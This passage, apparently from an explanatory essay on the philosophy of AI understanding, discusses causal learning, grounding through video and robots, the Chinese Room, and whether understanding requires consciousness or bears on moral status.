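More specifically, Goddu and colleagues argue that people get their idea of a cause from acting and from watching others act, and that no amount of prediction can supply it. Suppose colored lights appear on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red. Anyone can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colors, or that covering the light would make the colors disappear.

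The first half of this argument fits the experiments with planets, in which a network predicted orbits almost perfectly without applying the law of gravitation. The second half seems too strong, because astronomers understand orbits even though nobody has ever moved a planet to see what would happen. Goddu and colleagues could answer that astronomers have pushed and dropped other objects. But that would mean astronomers can carry an idea of cause from one domain to another, and written descriptions of experiments might let a model do something similar. Such descriptions report what happened when someone changed one thing and left the rest alone, so a model that learns to predict them is learning from other people's actions. What-if questions about unfamiliar mechanisms could test whether it learns enough.

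No such test would settle the comparison with maps. Goddu and colleagues also say that language models have no tasks of their own and only perform ours. This argument is about whether a model is an agent with needs and interests, so a perfect record of a clock or a solar system wouldn't affect it.

### Learning from video or through a body

A network that learns from video has one advantage over a language model, because light from a real ball produces the pixels without anyone describing the ball. Chen and colleagues think a system with both visual and verbal input plausibly understands strawberries more deeply than one with only words, since strawberries have had more chances to influence it.

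Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine a network trained on recordings from brain implants, which capture everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes. The network learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. It connects the word "football" with the sight of a football and the movements of a kick, but it has never touched a football. Like a language model, it has learned from other people's interactions with the world. Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another, and that something still has to connect the sensory representations with the world.

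They do accept that such recordings contain far more information about the world's structure than text does, but a network won't necessarily use that information to represent objects. The network trained on Rayworld's moving discs apparently worked without a map of where the discs were.

Unlike a viewer, a robot that learns from its own actions can push a ball, see where it goes, and try again with a harder push. Goddu and colleagues consider this kind of learning essential, though they might still deny that the robot has goals of its own. Learning this way also gives the robot's internal states a clearer function. If a state represents a cup as ten centimeters to the left of where it is, the robot's hand misses it, and training can correct the error. On accounts that require the right causal history, then, a robot has a better claim to understand cups than a language model. For Searle, neither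 has any claim to understand them if a program explains everything it does.

### Feeling, imagining and consciousness

The feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide in people, who often think they understand zippers and flush toilets until they try to explain how these work. The feeling would be no more reliable in a machine, so a model's report of an "aha!" experience wouldn't show that it understood anything.

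A separate claim is that grasping a physical system is itself a conscious act. Chen and colleagues write that philosophers used to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but that some recent work treats something like conscious imagining as essential. Their example is the size of the Sun, which has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. Many people can repeat that number without getting much from it. The cube root of 1,300,000 is about 109, so if the Sun were a bowling ball 22 centimeters across, the Earth would be a peppercorn 2 millimeters across. Someone who sees the two side by side seems to grasp a fact they previously only knew. This may be a deeper understanding of the same fact, or a kind of understanding that beings without consciousness can't have.

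People who have noticed the rule for neighboring gears no longer picture the row of 101 gears, which is a reason to doubt that imagining is essential. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could reply that noticing the rule is also a conscious experience, though not a mental picture. But a physicist still understands Newton's laws while asleep, so they would have to say that the sleeper's understanding is an ability to grasp the laws consciously later. That raises the question of what a system with all the physicist's other abilities would be missing. It is hard to think of a what-if question about gears that only a conscious being could answer.

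Experience is more plausibly necessary for understanding people. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she can't define the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even in this case, experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps nobody can form a good internal model of love without having loved, but once the model exists, the model itself constitutes the understanding. The same could be true of someone who learns how water behaves by watching and feeling it pour.

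Experience may also explain some of the Chinese Room's appeal. Chen and colleagues point out that reading a story in Chinese presumably feels different to a Chinese speaker than matching shapes feels to the person in the room, and that this may affect whom we credit with understanding. If so, the example persuades partly because an experience is missing, and people who think understanding doesn't require experience have less reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that anyone who rejects Searle's way of linking understanding with consciousness can hold that either could exist without the other. A program might understand language without being conscious, and a sophisticated robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

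State tracking is not by itself evidence of consciousness. An ordinary chess program keeps a perfect record of the board, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that it experiences the game. Probes and interventions can show what information a network carries and uses, but there is no accepted way to infer from this what, if anything, the network experiences. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have no widely accepted measure of experience. They also report evidence that people attribute experiences to AI systems anyway, and that this influences whether people think the systems understand.

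Deciding whether an AI system understands therefore doesn't settle whether it has *moral status*, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Many people think moral status depends on whether a being can suffer. A mouse can suffer even though it doesn't understand gears, and a network that does understand them might not be able to suffer. If understanding is defined to include experience, then any system that understands is also conscious, but we would need evidence of experience before concluding that it understands.
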